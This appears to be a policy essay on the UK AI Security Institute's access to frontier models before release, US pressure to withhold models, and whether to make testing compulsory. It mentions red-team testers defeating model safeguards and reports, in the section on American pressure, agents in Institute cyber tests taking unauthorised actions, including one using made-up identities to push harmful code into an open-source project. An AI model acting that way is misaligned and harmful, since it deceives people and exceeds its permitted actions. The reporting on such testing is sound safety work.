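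The scores also depend heavily on the conditions of the test. The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, so staff had to build in ways for it to recover from errors. They acknowledged that a version better suited to tools might have scored higher. In the first row of the table, the British testers' best score in November was 36%, but one of the older models reached 46% in December. All of those older models had been in the November comparison, and the institutes described the set of challenges in the same words both times. The testers had probably become better at getting results out of the models. US AISI and UK AISI expected users, with much more time, to find further ways to improve the Anthropic model's performance and defeat its safeguards. They added that nobody should treat their results as showing whether a system was safe or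 fit for release.

In November the Institute's director and its chief technology officer, Ilott and Leung, reported in *Our First Year* that the Institute had tested 16 models. They named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with it, but not Meta. The total includes both unreleased models and models already on sale, and they did not say how many there were of each, so the figure doesn't show how often companies gave access before release. Some time after the Institute changed its name in 2025, Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported that it had still published performance tests for only two models, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

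### Testing without powers

The Ada Lovelace Institute had argued in May that better access would not be enough. Its researchers had spoken to dozens of people who worked on AI evaluation or in industries with established safety rules, such as pharmaceuticals. They warned that a small change to a product can alter its behaviour unpredictably, so testing one version may reveal little about the version the public gets. They also thought that testing a model in isolation gives limited information about the products other companies build on it. The trouble with o1's tools later that year was a mild example of the first problem.

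Their main complaint was that the Institute could not stop a release or attach conditions to it. They compared this to testing a new drug by standards the manufacturer had set, with no regulator able to refuse approval. They wanted Parliament to give the Institute and other regulators the power to demand models, training data and documentation, and to block products that seemed too dangerous. They noted that established safety systems of this kind typically cost more than £100 million a year to run, and that the industry might have to pay through fees.

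They concluded that a testing regime is "only meaningful with pre-market approval powers", which overstates a good case. UK AISI staff argued in their account of early lessons that outside tests can help a developer strengthen its safeguards even though they certify nothing. Greg Clark's second question in April was whether any developer had done so, and the published tests do not show whether any had. Anthropic learned before the October launch that testers could routinely get past the safeguards they had tried. The institutes' summary does not record what, if anything, the company changed before releasing the model.

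## Access and legislation in 2025 and 2026

In April 2024 Greg Clark asked whether any developer had changed a model because of the Institute's tests. The companies gave the first detailed answer in autumn 2025, which Whittaker summarises in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. OpenAI had let the Institute attack the safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. The testers found more than a dozen weaknesses, and OpenAI changed its products, policy enforcement and filter training in response. Anthropic redesigned parts of the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 after several rounds of testing by the Institute and its American counterpart. The companies chose what to publish, but they had little reason to invent faults in their own products.

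They had also given much deeper access than in 2024, when testers mostly sent prompts to a finished model. Anthropic supplied versions of its systems that the public never saw, from several stages of development, along with internal security information, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026).

Google DeepMind, which had been the most forthcoming company in 2024, became less open in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and at first did not answer when journalists asked whether it had shared the model with governments. On 29 August, in an open letter organised by PauseAI's British branch, 60 parliamentarians from several parties accused Google DeepMind of violating international pledges on safe AI development. The signatories, who included the former defence secretary Des Browne, complained that Google had released the model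 without details of its safety testing, which "sets a dangerous precedent". Google DeepMind told TIME that it had shared the model with the Institute and several outside experts, but Google said the Institute received it only after the release.

The Institute therefore got access to Gemini 2.5 Pro no earlier than the public did. Google had not broken any published promise to Britain, but Google DeepMind was the only leading developer whose models the Bletchley chair's statement had left for Britain to test.

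### What ministers would disclose

By January 2026 Google DeepMind had given the Institute early access to Gemini 3, according to a parliamentary question that month. The questioner asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it tests or has access to. He cited commercial and security sensitivities, much as Donelan had in 2024.

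In October 2025 Narayan, a government minister, told the UK Parliament that the Institute had tested over 30 models since November 2023, up from the 16 it had reported a year earlier. Both totals combined tests done before and after release. In April 2026 he still gave the figure as "over 30", so either testing had slowed or officials had not updated the number.

The government was more open when it had good news. On 20 May 2026, according to Westminster Brief, Narayan told MPs that the Institute had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed models, and he named Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Mythos is a family of models that are strong at finding software flaws. The Institute had published an evaluation of a preview version in April. The preview was the first model to complete the Institute's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

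### Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. The two share the same underlying model, but Mythos lets vetted researchers do cybersecurity and biology work that Fable blocks. Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations for the time being, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to other partners in the US and abroad.

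About a week later the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given the model to the Institute before release, although comparable American organisations had received it. That same week the Institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the company rated as having a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability, according to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*.

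Google had already kept Gemini 2.5 Pro from the Institute before launch. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* therefore relayed a false claim that no company had previously done this with a major model. Politico's 2024 report about Claude 3 also casts doubt on Jones's narrower claim that Anthropic had never done so before. The Mythos 5.1 case was more serious than Google's because the testers could use Gemini 2.5 Pro once it was on sale. Anthropic never put Mythos 5.1 on general sale, and Fable 5.1 blocked some of the work that the Institute most needed to examine.

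The British government did not criticise Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson, quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, said the Institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", and pointed to its test of Astra. Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision.

### The evidence of American pressure

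British officials suspected, with some reason, that American companies were turning protectionist to align with the Trump administration. In June, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, Anthropic had taken Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline, days after unveiling them, to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. OpenAI then restricted GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. Trump had also signed an executive order that month for a framework under which officials could vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order described companies' participation as voluntary.

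On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the Institute until American officials had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing models with partners, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

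Officials on both sides have anonymously confirmed the request. The Institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model, but nobody has confirmed that the request was the reason. Politico wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request so far. Butcher (2026) goes further in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writing that a White House order prompted Anthropic to restrict the model.

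Anthropic's announcement supports Butcher's version because it linked wider access to talks with the US government. The test of Astra counts against Butcher's version. If the policy covered every new frontier model, OpenAI should have held Astra back too, unless the US government had already finished reviewing it. Ticong raises a similar problem, that the Institute had been able to test Mythos 5 even though American officials had restricted it.

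Anthropic's pause of some external cyber evaluations may also have made it less willing to supply its next model, though neither Anthropic nor the government has offered this explanation. The pause followed 122 cyber tests of agents that the Institute ran in late July. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions across ten of the tests, and Mythos 5 was the model behind 17 of those actions. In one case an agent tried to get harmful code into a genuine open-source project, using made-up identities to win over a maintainer. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no real-world harm. The Institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. American pressure still seems more likely to be the main cause, given what Anthropic wrote at the launch.

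It is also unclear how many models the companies withheld. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, treated the White House request as a second refusal by Anthropic, just after the release of Claude Opus 5.5. But Stan, describing the same reporting, names only Mythos 5.1 as a model the Institute actually lacked access to.

The administration soon reversed its request. The Telegraph reported the change on 11 October and credited lobbying by Narayan, who confirmed the next day that the Institute would keep its early access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, counting from Politico's report. Counting from the release of Mythos 5.1, it lasted 40 days. In *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, Stan (2026) reported that Narayan was "very confident" that Britain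 would be able to test the latest models. He also said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Access seems to have resumed for Anthropic's next release. When the company launched Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 in November, its system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's abilities and risks, had a section on testing by the Institute. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists it among the sections on alignment, or whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Since developers normally publish these reports at launch, the Institute very probably had access before then.

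### Labour's promised bill

Throughout this period the government could have asked Parliament to make access compulsory. Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Peter Kyle, the first Labour Technology Secretary, told technology executives that a bill would focus on large language models. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* reported that the bill would also make the Institute an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day. In January 2025 the government told the Commons science committee that it still intended to give the Institute a legal basis.

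Under that plan, Parliament could make the Institute permanent, and protect it from a minister who wanted to close it, without requiring any company to hand over a model.

The government's promise of legislation weakened in July 2025. Asked about mandatory testing on 8 July, junior minister Feryal Clark told Parliament that the government "will bring forward AI legislation" and deliver on its manifesto. Ten days later, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), she was asked whether the Institute would get statutory powers. She replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use", and did not mention legislation. Regulating at the point of use means regulating what a bank or a hospital does with AI, not how a developer builds it.

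Narayan gave similar answers after taking over the brief. Asked in April 2026 about requiring independent assessments of dangerous systems before anyone develops them, he told Parliament that point-of-use rules were right for the "vast majority" of AI systems. That wording left room for an exception for frontier models, the only ones the manifesto had promised to regulate, but he did not propose one.

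On 20 May, an MP asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were enough. He pointed to existing rules and to new powers to apply the law on illegal content to chatbots. The Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked, "Where is the Government's AI Bill?" Narayan answered that ministers had delivered 75% of their AI opportunities action plan, but did not mention a bill.

On 8 July he was more open to the idea, telling Parliament that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). But he defended the voluntary system, noting that the Institute already received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 less than eight weeks later.

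In October, according to Butcher, Narayan was preparing to say in a speech that the leading laboratories could not be left to regulate themselves. Sunak, from the other party, had made the same complaint three years earlier. The legislation Narayan planned to announce with the speech was narrower. It would amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to give companies running critical national infrastructure stricter duties to report AI-related security breaches. The government would learn more about attacks as a result, but the amendment would not give the Institute any models to test.

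The Labour backbencher Alex Sobel was due in September to present a separate bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI had drafted. It would ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain and require the government to monitor possible precursors. Backbench bills rarely pass without government support.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote on 17 November that the Institute still had no power to compel companies and would need legislation to get it. Ministers had announced no plan for compulsory testing by August. It is unclear whether they have one now, though they may be preparing a bill or a consultation.

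### Whether to make testing compulsory

Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, argued in the May session that the voluntary approach had already failed. She said the Institute's work before release had not stopped Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing over 3 million sexualised images. She added that even Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, wanted mandatory vetting. Narayan replied that many of the images were already illegal and that the government would enforce the law.

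His reply did not answer her point, because enforcement comes after the harm. But her example does not quite show that access should be compulsory. If the Institute had tested that version of Grok, either its tests did not look for this kind of harm or it could not make xAI act on the results. If the Institute had not tested it, a right of access might have helped. Narayan had refused in January to say whether xAI was giving access, so MPs could not tell whether the Institute had tested that version.

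Mythos 5.1 is better evidence for a law. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth". Ticong notes that tests after launch can still find problems, but too late for the developer to change the safeguards beforehand. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thought the British testers had more capacity overall than their American counterparts, so a review in Washington would not fully replace theirs.

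The case for leaving access voluntary rests partly on the 2025 work. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Institute unreleased versions and confidential details of their defences, probably more than a statute would have required. They could share this knowing that the testers had no power to fine them or stop a release. If the Institute became a regulator, any weakness a company revealed might count against that company, and its lawyers would advise it to hand over only what the law required. A voluntary arrangement is also quicker to adapt. eWeek points out that a legal duty would have to specify whether it covered only the base model or also an agent with tools, passwords and network access.

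These are good reasons not to make the Institute a regulator, but weaker reasons not to legislate at all. Parliament could require a minimum period of access, leave enforcement to a separate body and let companies offer more. Sunak's objection that nobody could legislate for what they did not understand is also weaker now that the state has tested over 30 models.

The harder problem is that most of the leading developers are American. Mythos 5.1 was available only to organisations in the United States, so a British law that required testing before a model went on sale in Britain would not have applied to it. Under a law with a wider reach, Anthropic might have faced a British demand for the model and an American request to withhold it. A company in that position could keep its products out of Britain, which would hurt British users. Google DeepMind is in London, so it would find such a law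 much harder to escape. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public, and a duty to share models before release would probably have worked in that case.

Some analysts doubt that early access to American models will last, whatever Parliament does. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British strategy that relied on the Institute beyond the next two years "unserious". Cavanaugh and Camilleri are less pessimistic, but they want the Institute to depend less on early access. They suggest it help build up British testing firms and do more research on neglected problems, such as how to trace the actions of AI agents. It could do both without a company's permission, but ministers would not learn from either what an unreleased model can do.
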